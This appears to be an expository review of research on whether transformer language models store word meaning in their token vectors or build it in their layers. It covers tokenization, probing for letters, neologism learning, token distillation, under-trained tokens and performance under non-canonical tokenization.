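# Where transformer language models construct word meaning: stored token vectors and computation in the layers

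## The question: tokens, token vectors and layers

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes text as a sequence of numbered units, called tokens, and computes at each point a probability for every token that could come next. A token can be a word, a piece of a word, a single character or a byte. The model stores one vector (a list of numbers, often thousands long) for each token, and a stack of layers transforms the vectors of the input text. Training sets the numbers in both the stored vectors and the layers, so both could hold what the model has learned about the meanings of words. Researchers disagree about how much each part contributes. The disagreement matters more because many words, as people type them, don't have their own token.

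### From a string to tokens

A separate program, the tokenizer, turns text into tokens before the model processes it. Most current models use byte-pair encoding. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes its steps. To build a vocabulary, the algorithm splits a large collection of text into bytes and merges the most frequent pair of neighbours into a new token. It then counts the pairs again and repeats the process. If "t" followed by "h" is the most common pair, "th" enters the vocabulary, and "th" followed by "e" may be merged next. The tokenizer keeps the list of merges in order. It splits new text into bytes and applies the merges in that order, so the same string always yields the same tokens.

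That sequence is the string's canonical tokenization. Any other sequence that spells the same string is non-canonical. Zheng and colleagues give the example of "cat" with the space before it. Canonically this is a single token, but the vocabulary also contains a bare space, "cat", "c" and "at", so it can also be written as the space plus "cat", or as the space plus "c" plus "at". The number of non-canonical tokenizations grows exponentially with the length of the text, and ordinary training never includes them.

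Tokens correspond only loosely to words, since changing a word's casing can change its tokens. *What do tokens know about their characters* (Kaushal and Mahowald, 2022) lists how the tokenizer of GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, tokenizes variants of "signature". This tokenizer attaches a preceding space to the word, so the space also affects which tokens result.

| String | Canonical tokens |
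|---|---|
| " signature" | one token |
| " Signature" | one token |
| "signature" | sign + ature |
| "SIGNATURE" | SIGN + ATURE |
| "sIGNATURE" | s + IGN + ATURE |
| "SigNature" | S + ig + Nature |

These forms are split differently only because some are more frequent than others. Lower-case "signature" after a space is common enough for the merges to produce a single token, but "SIGNATURE" is not. The two have no tokens in common, and their token IDs don't reflect their shared spelling. "SigNature" ends in the token "Nature", which is a different word.

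This much variation is common. Kaushal and Mahowald searched a sixth of the Pile, the text collection used to train GPT-J, for every form of 466 common long words, including forms one typing error away. On average, each word had about 213 different tokenizations. About six came from casing alone, and most of the rest came from misspellings and other variants.

Experiments on word meaning use both odd strings and odd tokenizations to disrupt the input, and the two are easy to confuse. The sequence s + IGN + ATURE is the canonical tokenization of an odd string. Splitting the ordinary string " signature" into " sign" and "ature" changes only the tokens.

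### From tokens to a prediction

Take "SIGNATURE". The tokenizer passes on two numbers, the IDs of "SIGN" and "ATURE". *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) describes the rest as a chain: a lookup table turns each ID into a vector, the layers transform the vectors, and a last step turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The lookup is

$$h_i^{(0)} = E[t_i]$$

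Here $t_i$ is the ID of the token at position $i$ in the text. $E$ is the input table, with $V$ rows (one for each token in the vocabulary) and $d$ columns. $E[t_i]$ is the row for that token, called its token vector, and $h_i^{(0)}$ is the hidden state at position $i$ before any layer has acted. In the baseline model from *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (Bochkov, 2026), $V$ is 49,152 and $d$ is 2,048, so the table holds about 100 million numbers, or about 5.6 percent of the model's parameters.

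Some models add a second vector, which depends only on position, to the token vector. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) includes this sum in its formal definition of the input. Other models add position information in the attention computation. In both cases, a token's stored vector is the same wherever the token occurs.

Each layer then makes two additions:

$$u_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}\big(h_1^{(\ell-1)}, \dots, h_i^{(\ell-1)}\big)$$

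$$h_i^{(\ell)} = u_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{FFN}^{(\ell)}\big(u_i^{(\ell)}\big)$$

Each layer $\ell$, numbered from 1 to $L$, has an attention part, $\mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}$, and a feed-forward part, $\mathrm{FFN}^{(\ell)}$. $u_i^{(\ell)}$ is the value after the first addition and before the second. The formulas leave out a normalisation step that rescales the vectors.

Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that run in parallel. For position $i$, a head computes a weight for every position up to and including $i$, takes a weighted average of vectors derived from those positions, and adds the result to the vector at $i$. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that one set of learned numbers determines where the information comes from and a separate set determines what gets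 copied.

The feed-forward layer works on each position separately. It projects the vector into a larger space, applies a non-linear function, and projects the result back down to $d$ numbers. Many researchers say that attention moves information between positions and the feed-forward layers add new information. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) reports this generalisation but notes that some attention heads also store facts.

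After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector $h_i^{(L)}$ by the output table $W_U$ to get the scores $z_i = W_U h_i^{(L)}$, one for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities.

Since every step is an addition, the final hidden state is a sum:

$$h_i^{(L)} = E[t_i] + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big(a_i^{(\ell)} + f_i^{(\ell)}\big)$$

where $a_i^{(\ell)}$ and $f_i^{(\ell)}$ are what the attention and feed-forward parts of layer $\ell$ added at position $i$. Elhage and colleagues call the running sum the residual stream. The token vector stays in it to the end unless some layer cancels it by adding its negative. A trace of the word late in the model is therefore no proof that a layer put it there.

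In GPT-type models, attention also draws only on the current and earlier positions. The position of "SIGN" receives no information from "ATURE", so a representation of the whole word can form only at "ATURE" or later.

Elhage and colleagues analyze a model with no layers between the tables. Such a model can at best learn which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". After "ATURE", it would give the same prediction whether the word was "SIGNATURE" or "TEMPERATURE".

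### Three positions

In *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, Bochkov (2025) uses the phrase "I can wRiTe" to ask where a model's understanding of a word comes from. Current models handle such a phrase without trouble, although the input contains no token for "write", only something like "w", "R", "i", "T" and "e". The vector for a letter can hardly hold the meaning of one particular word that contains it. The split into five letters is schematic, and real tokenizers often leave larger pieces. For example, GPT-J's tokenizer splits " signaTure" into " sign", "a", "T" and "ure". The puzzle remains with larger pieces, because a piece can have a meaning of its own that is wrong for the whole word, as "Nature" does in "SigNature".

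One answer is that word meaning comes mainly from the token vectors. This idea builds on word2vec, a small 2013 network that assigned each word one fixed vector. Words with similar uses had nearby vectors, and "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gave a vector near "queen". Grindrod (2024), in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, applies the idea to transformers. On this account, a token vector is the word's standing meaning, the part that stays the same from use to use, and attention modifies it in every context.

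Part of the argument is that token vectors and final hidden states have the same format. Both are lists of numbers of the same length, and the layers turn token vectors into final hidden states, so anyone who attributes meaning to the hidden states has little reason to deny it to the token vectors. This argument is weak on its own, because a list of random numbers can also have the right length. Grindrod acknowledges that token vectors might be deficient in some other way, and responds with evidence about what they contain.

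Bochkov (2025) argues that the layers build meaning. The paper calls token vectors "structural primitives" that identify the symbols, with meaning arising as attention and feed-forward layers combine them. The evidence comes from models whose input vectors encode only the shapes of characters and stay fixed throughout training. Bochkov describes the opposing view as treating trained input vectors as "meaning vectors" where meaning is mainly stored. This is cruder than Grindrod's version of that view, in which attention modifies practically every token vector.

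The construction view resembles an earlier proposal in psycholinguistics. Jeffrey Elman proposed that there is no dedicated mental lexicon, and that a word's meaning is the pattern of activity it produces in a network, given the network's existing state.

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) argue that the model has a lexicon inside its layers. Their example is "unhappiness", which a tokenizer might split into "un", "h" and "appiness". Attention carries information from "un" and "h" to the position of "appiness". The feed-forward layers there respond to the combination by adding a vector for the whole word, which gradually comes to dominate the hidden state. They call this process detokenization and the store of word vectors an inner lexicon. They describe the lexicon as "soft" because several stored vectors may together make up one word, and more than one layer may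 hold the same word.

Bochkov's view is closer to that of Kaplan's group than the slogans suggest. Building a word's meaning purely from its pieces might work for "unhappiness", whose parts have meanings that add up. It cannot work for "signature" when the word is split into "S", "ig" and "Nature", because no general rule derives the meaning "a name at the foot of a letter" from those pieces. Training must have left an association specific to that word somewhere in the weights of the layers. Any account that moves word meaning out of the input table therefore needs something like a lexicon in the layers. The remaining dispute is whether the model retrieves the word in a distinct step, at identifiable layers, or whether the association is spread across the whole computation.

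The answer may also differ between words. Training could have stored a meaning for " signature" in its own row, but "SIGNATURE" has no such row.

### What ambiguous words settle

The word "bank" has one row in the table, so $E[t]$ is the same vector in "bank loan" and in "river bank", yet models treat the two differently. The difference has to come from the other tokens, through attention. Grindrod accepts this, and Bochkov would too. But it shows only that the layers select or adjust, which doesn't refute the standing-meaning view, because the row may well contain both senses, with the context selecting between them.

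Grindrod uses "rock" as an example. In BERT, an early transformer from Google, the nearest neighbours of its token vector include "stone", "boulder" and "cliff", but also "pop" and "punk", so the vector lies somewhere between the geological and musical senses. Grindrod finds this odd as a theory of meaning, because it treats two unrelated senses in the same way as the related senses of "book" (the physical object and the text). This doesn't undermine the claim that the token vector is informative. An ambiguous word needs context on all three positions, so ambiguity cannot decide between them.

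In a GPT-type model, the context that clarifies a word may also come too late to affect the hidden state at that word. In "the bank was steep", the hidden state at "bank" receives no information from "steep", so the model has to resolve the ambiguity at later positions.

### Three sources of word meaning

The contrast between "the table" and "the layers" hides a distinction between what the layers compute from a token alone and what they compute from its context. When " signature" is the first token of a text, attention at that position can draw only on the position itself, so everything the layers compute there depends on a single token ID. For each token in the vocabulary, the first layer therefore adds one fixed vector when that token comes first. In effect, the layer is a second lookup table whose vectors are computed rather than stored.

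Word meaning could come from the input table, from the layers' processing of a single token, or from the layers' combination of several tokens. Even if the input table contained no meaning, the first layer could give each token a fixed word meaning without combining it with other tokens. So if a model does well with meaningless token vectors, its layers must supply the meaning, but the result does not show whether they do so by processing each token separately or by combining tokens.

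Words split into several tokens are better evidence that the model combines information across tokens. "ATURE" could end "FEATURE", "TEMPERATURE" or "SIGNATURE", and the model could not determine which by processing that position alone.

### What counts as meaning

Philosophers of language often explain meaning by a relation to the world, so that "horse" means what it does because it picks out horses. Grindrod observes in the 2026 paper that such a relation is hard to find in vectors that come from text alone. Work on language models relies instead on the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words with similar patterns of use have similar meanings. Closeness between vectors then represents similarity in meaning. In the version Grindrod defends, a vector's neighbours matter more than its location, so a word can have the same meaning in two models with quite different vector spaces if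 the same words surround it in both.

Other experiments use different measures. Kaplan and colleagues measure word identity by testing whether the hidden state at the last fragment matches the whole word, or whether the model can reproduce the word from that vector alone. Zheng and colleagues measure how many benchmark questions a model still answers correctly when the tokenization of the question changes.

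These measures can give different results. A model may answer a question correctly with one word garbled because it can infer the answer from the rest of the sentence. It may recover the identity of a rare word it has learned almost nothing about. The neighbours of "rock" reflect the words it appears with, which don't fully capture what a rock is. Word identity is the narrowest measure, but it is useful for words split into fragments. If the hidden state of the last fragment matches that of the same word as a single token, later layers can treat the two alike.

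### Stored, decodable, used, needed

The statement that the meaning of "signature" is "in" a certain vector can express four different claims, and studies often switch between them.

In the strictest sense, "stored" means that the trained weights hold information specific to the word. A row of the input table or the weights of a feed-forward layer can store meaning in this way, but a hidden state cannot, because the model computes it again for every text.

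"Decodable" means that a method outside the model can recover the information from a vector. The usual method is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on the vectors. Kaushal and Mahowald trained probes that predict which letters a token contains from its GPT-J token vector. A successful probe can show that the information is present, but not whether any layer uses it. Because every token has its own vector, a flexible probe could also succeed by memorising an answer for each. Kaushal and Mahowald guarded against this by running the same probe on random vectors and scoring it only on tokens outside its training set.

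Testing whether the model *uses* the information requires an intervention, because the question is causal. In activation patching, researchers copy a vector from one run of the model into another and check whether the output changes accordingly. The probe can find information in a vector even when patching that vector doesn't produce the expected change.

"Needed" is the strongest claim and the easiest to misread, because there are two ways to test it. Deleting a component from a finished model shows whether that model depends on it. Training a new model without the component shows whether learning requires it. A finished model may fail without its token vectors even though a model trained without meaningful ones would have learned to manage. Bochkov's 2026 paper similarly distinguishes the utility of learned input rows from their necessity. Models with fixed, meaningless codes in place of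 the table still learned to complete sentences and predict missing last words, but the model with a learned table did better on several tasks.

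## What a token's stored vector contains

Word2vec produced only word vectors, as did GloVe, a 2014 method that fitted its vectors to counts of how often words occur near each other. No layers processed the vectors afterwards, so everything these methods learned about a word had to be stored in its vector. A transformer's layers can also store knowledge about words, so training could leave a lot of word meaning in the stored token vectors or almost none.

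### Groups of related words

Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, looked for meaning in the input table of RoBERTa-base, a 2019 model closely related to BERT. The table has 50,265 rows of 768 numbers. They sorted the rows into 200 groups with k-means, an algorithm that puts nearby vectors together, and read through the groups by hand. They set aside 74 groups that held word fragments, special symbols or variants of a single word. Among the rest, they list 67 as the clearest cases of grouping by meaning. One has "smell", "scent" and "aroma" near its centre, another has "split", "divided" and "separated", and there are groups for body parts, surnames and time zones. The table also reflects spelling and grammar. Some groups contain only capitalised words, only adverbs, or only words ending in "-ing".

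People can find a theme in almost any list of words, so labels that the authors chose after seeing the lists are soft evidence. Their second test avoids this problem. They took published ratings of thousands of English words on five scales: pleasantness, concreteness, how far a word's form resembles its meaning, how taboo it is, and the age at which people learn it. They divided each scale into bands. For each group, they then computed how probable its ratings would be if its words were a random draw from all the rated words:

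$$P(C) = \frac{m!}{C_1!\,C_2!\cdots C_k!}\,\prod_{j=1}^{k} p_j^{\,C_j}$$

Here $m$ is the number of rated words in the group, $C_j$ is the number of those words in band $j$, and $p_j$ is that band's share of all rated words. They compared each group's value with the values for 100,000 random draws of the same size, and counted the group as sensitive to a scale if its value was lower than nearly all of them. One group of 340 rated words, with "horrible" and "disgusting" near its centre, has 79 percent of its words in the three least pleasant bands, compared with 18 percent of all rated words.

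By this test, 60 of the 200 groups are sensitive to concreteness, 36 to age of learning, 27 to pleasantness, 9 to resemblance and 6 to taboo. Grindrod and Grindrod treat two of the six taboo groups as sampling errors. 73 groups are sensitive to at least one scale and 127 to none. The grouping is also coarse, with "chocolate", "purple" and "wooden" all near the centre of the same group. Grindrod and Grindrod didn't check whether distances between rows match people's judgements of how similar two words are, which would have been a stricter test.

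RoBERTa uses the same matrix for its input and output tables, so each row also determines its token's score in predictions. Words that fit the same gaps need similar scores, and this alone could give related words similar vectors. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) lists groups of related words in the output table of OLMoE, an open model, including one for bees and one for supernatural beings such as ghosts and wizards. The groups in RoBERTa may therefore result as much from the matrix's use in predicting tokens as from its use in representing the input.

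Mistral Nemo is a cleaner case because it has separate input and output tables. Bochkov plotted its input table in two dimensions and found that the points were mostly uniform overall, but that numbers, professions and animals each tended to lie closer together. Bochkov's own fixed vectors, made from the shapes of characters, group by token length instead. Bochkov infers that true semantic structure must arise entirely within the layers. That follows for the model with fixed vectors, but the Mistral Nemo plot is evidence against it for that model, because it shows some grouping by meaning before the first layer acts.

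Grindrod and Grindrod overreach in the opposite direction when they conclude that language models "still require a lexical store". The groups they found show that the stored vectors contain semantic information. But they didn't run the model's layers, so they couldn't test whether the layers use this information or whether a model needs it.

### Letters

A token's ID contains no information about its letters, so any spelling information in its stored vector must have come from training. This makes spelling a good test of how much detail the stored vectors contain.

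Kaushal and Mahowald trained a separate probe for each letter of the alphabet. Each probe was a small neural network that took one token vector and predicted whether the token contains that letter. Half the tokens in each dataset contained the letter, so guessing would be right about half the time. All forms of a word, such as "dictionary" and "dictionaries", went together into either the training or the test data, so that a probe couldn't succeed on one form because it had been trained on another. The score is F1, which combines the share of tokens with the letter that the probe finds and the share of its positive predictions that are right.

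| Source of the vectors | F1 | F1 with random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 93.70 | 48.36 |
| RoBERTa | 86.41 | 47.33 |
| GPT-2 | 84.25 | 52.31 |
| BERT (cased) | 78.50 | 47.08 |
| GloVe (300 numbers per word) | 67.57 | 49.57 |

In GPT-J, the probes detected a letter 95.2 percent of the time when it came first in the token and 94.5 percent when it came second. They still beat chance on letters ten or more places into the token. Rare tokens were no harder than common ones, which is evidence against the idea that the model had only learned the spelling of very common words like "the" from texts that print them letter by letter.

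Grammar partly explains GloVe's score, which is surprising because nothing in GloVe's training depends on spelling. About 12 percent of English words contain a "y", but 85 percent of adverbs do, so a probe that can recognise adverbs will often guess right. Kaushal and Mahowald measured this effect by giving probes only grammatical information (parts of speech and types of name). With labels predicted from GPT-J's vectors, these probes reached 61.24, so grammar explains only a small part of GPT-J's result.

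Kaushal and Mahowald suggest that variable tokenization explains more. A model that has learned which letters its tokens contain can relate a word's many token sequences without memorising each pair. To test this, they trained small word2vec-style models on text in which they split a share of the words at random. F1 rose from 63.23 with no random splits to 66.00 with 5 percent, then fell to 62.33 with 50 percent. The effect is small, and these models are much simpler than transformers, so for GPT-J the explanation is still a plausible guess.

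Hiraoka and Inui (2025) seem to contradict all this in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, which concludes that token vectors do not fully encode spelling. They trained probes to identify which of 26 letters was at a given position in a token, using the token vectors of four models with about seven billion parameters each. For Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2.5, the probes got the first letter right more than 80 percent of the time and did worse at each later position. For Amber, which has the smallest vocabulary, they did badly even on the first letter. Yet the models can spell. When prompted to write out tokens letter by letter, Llama 3 got 94.41 percent of them completely right.

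The two results are compatible because Kaushal and Mahowald's probes test only which letters a token contains, so they should give the same answers for "stop", "spot" and "post". A row could hold a token's letters and little about their order, or it could hold the order in a form that the probes didn't detect. Hiraoka and Inui had to use a non-linear probe because a linear one couldn't extract the letters at all, and an even more flexible probe with more training data might have extracted more.

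Hiraoka and Inui next applied the same kind of probe to hidden states in the layers. To predict the third letter of "token", for example, the probe used the hidden state at the point where the model has written "t o" and is about to write "k". The probes had some success in the early layers, less in the middle, and then improved sharply about 45 percent of the way through Llama 3. By the last layer they matched the model's own spelling. Hiraoka and Inui take this as evidence that the layers reconstruct the spelling.

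The late rise is weaker evidence than it looks. Just before the model writes "k", its final hidden state has to encode "k", wherever that information came from. The letters already written also make the next one easier to guess, such as "n" after "t o k e". Hiraoka and Inui suggest that the last layers may work like a character-level language model.

They also looked for the feed-forward units responsible, and kept those that ranked in the top 1 percent by influence for at least 75 percent of 1,000 tokens. Units that matter for so many tokens probably help with spelling in general, and they can't be where the model stores the spelling of "orange". The correct next letter becomes readable in the later layers, but it is unclear whether the order of the letters comes from the row or from weights in the layers that respond to it.

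### Training a single new vector

A token's stored vector shows what ordinary training puts into it, which may be much less than it could hold. To find out how much a vector can do, researchers add one new token to a trained model, freeze everything else, and train only the new token's vector. *One-shot and few-shot learning of word embeddings* (2017) used this method to teach a network a new word from one or a few sentences, because training the whole network on so little text would have damaged what it had already learned. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), a position paper, calls the method neologism learning and proposes using it to add words for concepts that people and models have no shared word for.

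Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested this on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They took ordinary questions and added a request for a certain kind of answer, with the new token in place of the adjective. For training, they paired these questions with answers that had the intended property, such as being one sentence long or flattering the user. They trained each vector on 2,100 examples and tested it on 100 new questions.

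Each vector's score was the share of the gap it closed between the model's normal answers and the training examples. The average score over seven properties was 92 percent. Gemma's normal answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the vector for one-sentence answers scored 98 percent. The lowest score was 36 percent, for long answers.

The model could often describe what the new word meant without having been trained on descriptions. When Hewitt and colleagues replaced the new token with the model's longer description of it, the description closed 83 percent of the gap on average. Some descriptions were strange. When asked for synonyms of the new word for one-sentence answers, Gemma offered "lack", and asking it for "a lack answer" cut its answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8.

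Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, compared new words against LoRA, a common method that trains small additional matrices inside the layers. The new words did better with the same data and training settings. Those settings may have favored one method over the other, but the result still shows that changing one row of the embedding matrix can strongly affect a model's behavior.

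It is less clear whether the new vector contains the concept. Gemma could already write short answers and flatter people, so the vector only had to trigger these abilities in the layers. Hewitt and colleagues also noticed that the trained vectors could become unusually long, unlike the rows that ordinary training produces.

An experiment with real words comes closer to the question of word meaning. Dobler, Elliott and de Melo (2025), in *Token Distillation*, start from words that the tokenizer splits, such as "palatable", which becomes " pal" + "at" + "able". They replace the pieces with one new token and train its vector $e$ so that the rest of the text produces the same hidden states as before:

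$$\min_{e}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\big\lVert H_{e}(i)-H(j)\big\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $s$ is a text snippet containing the word. $H(j)$ is the hidden state at position $j$ when the word is split into its original pieces, and $H_e(i)$ is the hidden state at position $i$ when the new token replaces those pieces. $M$ pairs the positions of the same later tokens in the two versions. The main experiments use at most 25 snippets per word, each of at most 50 tokens.

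Dobler and colleagues did this for biomedical terms in eight models and asked each model to define the terms. A larger model judged the definitions.

| What the model received in place of the word | Correct definitions |
|---|---|
| The original pieces | 95.8% |
| One vector, trained by distillation (best variant) | 83.3% |
| One vector, trained only to predict the next token | 59.4% |
| The average of the pieces' vectors | 18.6% |
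| A random vector | 0.1% |

One vector can thus replace several tokens and keep most of their accuracy. The gap is larger for multi-word names and sayings, such as "spill the beans", where the single vector is correct 66.6 percent of the time, compared with 90.0 percent for the original tokens.

The layers reach 95.8 percent when they process the pieces in order, but averaging the pieces' stored vectors gives only 18.6 percent. Most of what the model can report about these terms is therefore not available from a simple mixture of those vectors. Averaging exaggerates the gap somewhat, because it discards the pieces' order and produces a vector that the layers have never received as input. Dobler and colleagues explain the result by saying that the layers construct the meaning of a split word, and that their method extracts this meaning into the new vector.

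"Extracts" may be too strong. Twenty-five short snippets provide little information about what a medical term means, and the model had already learned the terms. The new vector may work more like an address that leads the layers to information they already store. This fits Dobler and colleagues' finding that in Llama 3 8B, matching only the hidden states of very early layers was enough to get good results. The vector then has to reproduce what those layers normally compute from the term's pieces, and the later layers can process the result as usual.

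In the same experiments, the models averaged 66.5 percent on multiple-choice medical questions with the original word pieces. They still averaged 57.5 percent when random vectors replaced frequent words from the questions, even though they could then define almost none of the terms.

### Under-trained tokens

A tokenizer often learns its vocabulary from different text than the model trains on. If a string is common in the tokenizer's text but nearly absent from the model's, it gets a token, but training rarely adjusts that token's stored vector to reflect its use. The best-known example, " SolidGoldMagikarp", comes from GPT-2's tokenizer. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, confirmed that it is under-trained in GPT-J, which uses the same tokenizer but trained on different data. It is not among their confirmed cases for GPT-2. A single document can create such tokens. StarCoder2's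 vocabulary has several long runs of "lorem ipsum" filler text because one file repeated them to show how long a Java variable name can be.

These tokens are a natural experiment because their stored vectors are bad, but the layers that process them are the same ones that process every other token. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) reports that developers seldom identify these tokens, but Land and Bartolo show that they can be detected from the tables of stored vectors.

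Their method depends on whether the model has separate input and output tables. If it does, an input row receives a training signal only when its token occurs in the text. Many training set-ups also apply weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step, so rows of unused tokens drift towards zero. A very short vector is therefore suspicious. If the model has a single shared table, every row changes at every step, because the model has to give every token a score. Tokens that are never the right answer all get pushed in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo take the average $u$ of some rows that they know to be unused, and compute the cosine distance of every other row $E_i$ from it:

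$$1-\frac{E_i\cdot u}{\lVert E_i\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert}$$

A token with a small distance is likely under-trained. In OLMo, an open model whose developers supplied token counts, these measures correlated with the counts over the whole range from rare to very common tokens. A token's row therefore also contains some information about how often the token occurred in training.

Land and Bartolo then tested the 2 percent most suspicious tokens in each model with prompts that ask for a string to be repeated. They counted a token as confirmed if the model gave it a probability below 1 percent on every prompt. Typically, 0.1 to 1 percent of a vocabulary failed this test. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o replaced many such strings with something else and then failed to distinguish the two, or they repeated themselves endlessly.

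This test is imperfect evidence about input vectors because the model must also produce the token to repeat it, and training has lowered the scores of never-used tokens. A model might read a token correctly and still be unable to output it.

In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran broader tests on ten models, including Qwen3.8-27B and two versions of Gemma 4. They asked each model to repeat every token in its vocabulary, spell it and count its characters. Between 12 and 20 percent of the tokens failed at least one task. This category is much wider than under-trained tokens because it includes strings that a model understands but whose letters it miscounts. Just over half of the failing tokens, or about 8 percent of all the vocabularies combined, failed the repetition task.

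The researchers then gave the models the same strings spelled with other tokens. For example, when "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, was a single token, the model described a game about building forts. For each failing token, they searched for other token sequences that spell the same string, tried up to eight, and kept the best one if it passed further checks. With these replacements, 85.1 percent of the failing tokens passed all three tasks. If only failures to repeat count as failures, the figure is 82.2 percent.

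Those numbers describe the best split the search found, and the final tests used prompts that were not part of the search. An ordinary split does much worse. Undoing only the last merge, so that the model receives the two parts the tokenizer joined to make the token, repaired 38 to 44 percent in three models.

Smaller tokens also make two of the tasks easier simply because they expose more of the letters that the model has to list or count, and repetition requires only copying. Questions about the thing that the string names are more informative. On these, the average accuracy of five models rose from 43.7 to 69.3 percent with smaller tokens. The models had evidently learned something about these names that they could not access from the single token.

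A token can also fail when its row is well trained. *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) studies tokens that contain part of a character. Many non-Latin characters take two or three bytes, and byte-pair encoding can merge bytes across the boundary between characters. The researchers paired such tokens from different scripts to make unlikely phrases in which the leftover bytes formed a valid character. They used only tokens from the better-trained half of each vocabulary. Llama 3.1 could not repeat 48 percent of these phrases with any of four prompts. When the researchers split the same phrases at character boundaries, the failure rate fell to 5 percent. It fell from 73 to 1 percent in Mistral Nemo but rose from 49 to 55 percent in Command-R, and the researchers could not establish why it rose. They suspect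 that an incomplete token's vector is ambiguous because its stray bytes can belong to unrelated characters, and that the model relies on familiar neighbouring tokens to identify the intended character.

These failures show that the layers depend on the row to identify the token, since nothing else identifies it at its own position. They don't show that the row normally holds the meaning. If the model's knowledge about "fortawesome" had been only in that token's row, splitting the string could not have recovered it. The repair works because weights elsewhere in the model connect the sequence of pieces with the right facts.

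An under-trained token has a faulty row, and the layers have also never learned to respond to it. GlitchEdit, an older repair method, helps separate these two problems because it changes only the row, blending it with the rows of similar, normal tokens. In Tang and colleagues' comparison, it repaired 58.4 percent of the failing tokens, so in those cases the existing layers could process the token once its row resembled those they had trained with. Models trained from the start with fixed, meaningless vectors learn to respond to them, so an arbitrary row is not a problem in itself.

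Splitting a token into smaller ones can hurt a model's performance, although Zheng and colleagues found models generally robust to non-canonical tokenizations. In Qwen3.8-27B, Tang and colleagues deleted the merge that produces the faulty token "rastructure". The tokenizer then split "Infrastructure" into three pieces instead of producing a single token. The model had passed all three tasks on the single token but failed on the pieces. When the researchers deleted the last merge behind every faulty token at once, 6.5 percent of the tokens that Qwen3.8-27B had processed correctly began to fail, as did 9.7 percent in Llama 3.1 8B.

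## How models behave when words are split, recased or misspelled

Deleting a merge changes the tokens of only some words. Zheng and colleagues split the unchanged text of entire benchmark questions into tokens in two unusual ways to measure how much of a model's performance survives. In random tokenization, they drew one sequence at random from all those that divide the canonical tokens further. In character-level tokenization, they made every character a separate token. The input table then supplies vectors only for single characters, so the layers have to construct the meaning of longer words.

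Zheng and colleagues tested three open models with seven or eight billion parameters on 20 benchmarks. All three had gone through instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with good responses after a model has learned from raw text. They report retention, the share of its canonical score that a model keeps.

| Model | Random tokens | Characters | Characters, multiple choice only | Characters, short answers only |
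|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 92.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% | 76.8% | 82.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% | 59.2% | 65.4% |

Models generally performed worse when words were split more finely. Zheng and colleagues varied the fineness by skipping each of the tokenizer's merges with a set probability, and average performance fell as the sequences got longer. All three models kept more of their score when they could write a short answer than when they had to pick an option directly. Zheng and colleagues suspect that writing a response helps because the model writes it in canonical tokens, which gives it some normal text to draw on.

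### Correcting for guesses

Retention makes weak results look better than they are, because a model that understands nothing still gets some multiple-choice questions right. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions with four options each, so guessing gives about 25 percent. With character tokens, OLMo fell from 77.0 to 32.4 percent on it. That is 42 percent of its original score, but guessing alone would have kept most of it. A fairer measure subtracts the chance score $c$ from both the new score and the canonical one:

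$$\text{retention above chance} = \frac{s_{\text{new}} - c}{s_{\text{canonical}} - c}$$

For OLMo this gives $(32.4 - 25)/(77.0 - 25)$, or about 14 percent.

| ARC-Challenge | Canonical | Characters | Score retained | Margin over chance retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 86.4 | 83.8 | 97% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 53.8 | 71% | 56% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 77.0 | 32.4 | 42% | 14% |

The correction barely affects Qwen, so the surprising result holds for the best of the three models. Llama lost almost half of its margin, and OLMo did little better than guessing. The averages also include at least one meaningless figure, Qwen's 93 percent retention on Winogrande. Each Winogrande question has two options, and Qwen scored only 46.0 percent with canonical tokens, which is below chance.

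The corrected figures can err in the other direction and exaggerate how much understanding a model has lost. The formula is based on the assumption that a model that cannot read a question picks evenly among the options, but a model that sometimes gives an invalid answer instead will score below chance.

Short-answer benchmarks mostly avoid this problem because guesses are almost never right. With character tokens, OLMo, the weakest model, still answered 35.2 percent of the general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA correctly, down from 70.0, and 38.1 percent of the school maths problems in GSM8K, down from 73.9. It could therefore often recover enough from single letters to answer correctly, though only about half as often as before.

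### Tasks that improve

Zheng and colleagues also found four tasks on which Llama did better with unusual tokens. Its scores on two of them, counting letters and making up phrases for acronyms, rose by 7 to 8 points with character tokens, which expose the letters. A third task was adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers. Llama's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100 + 000 + 0. Grouping them from the right, as 1 + 000 + 000, lined the tokens up with the thousands and raised accuracy from 36.5 to 70.2 percent.

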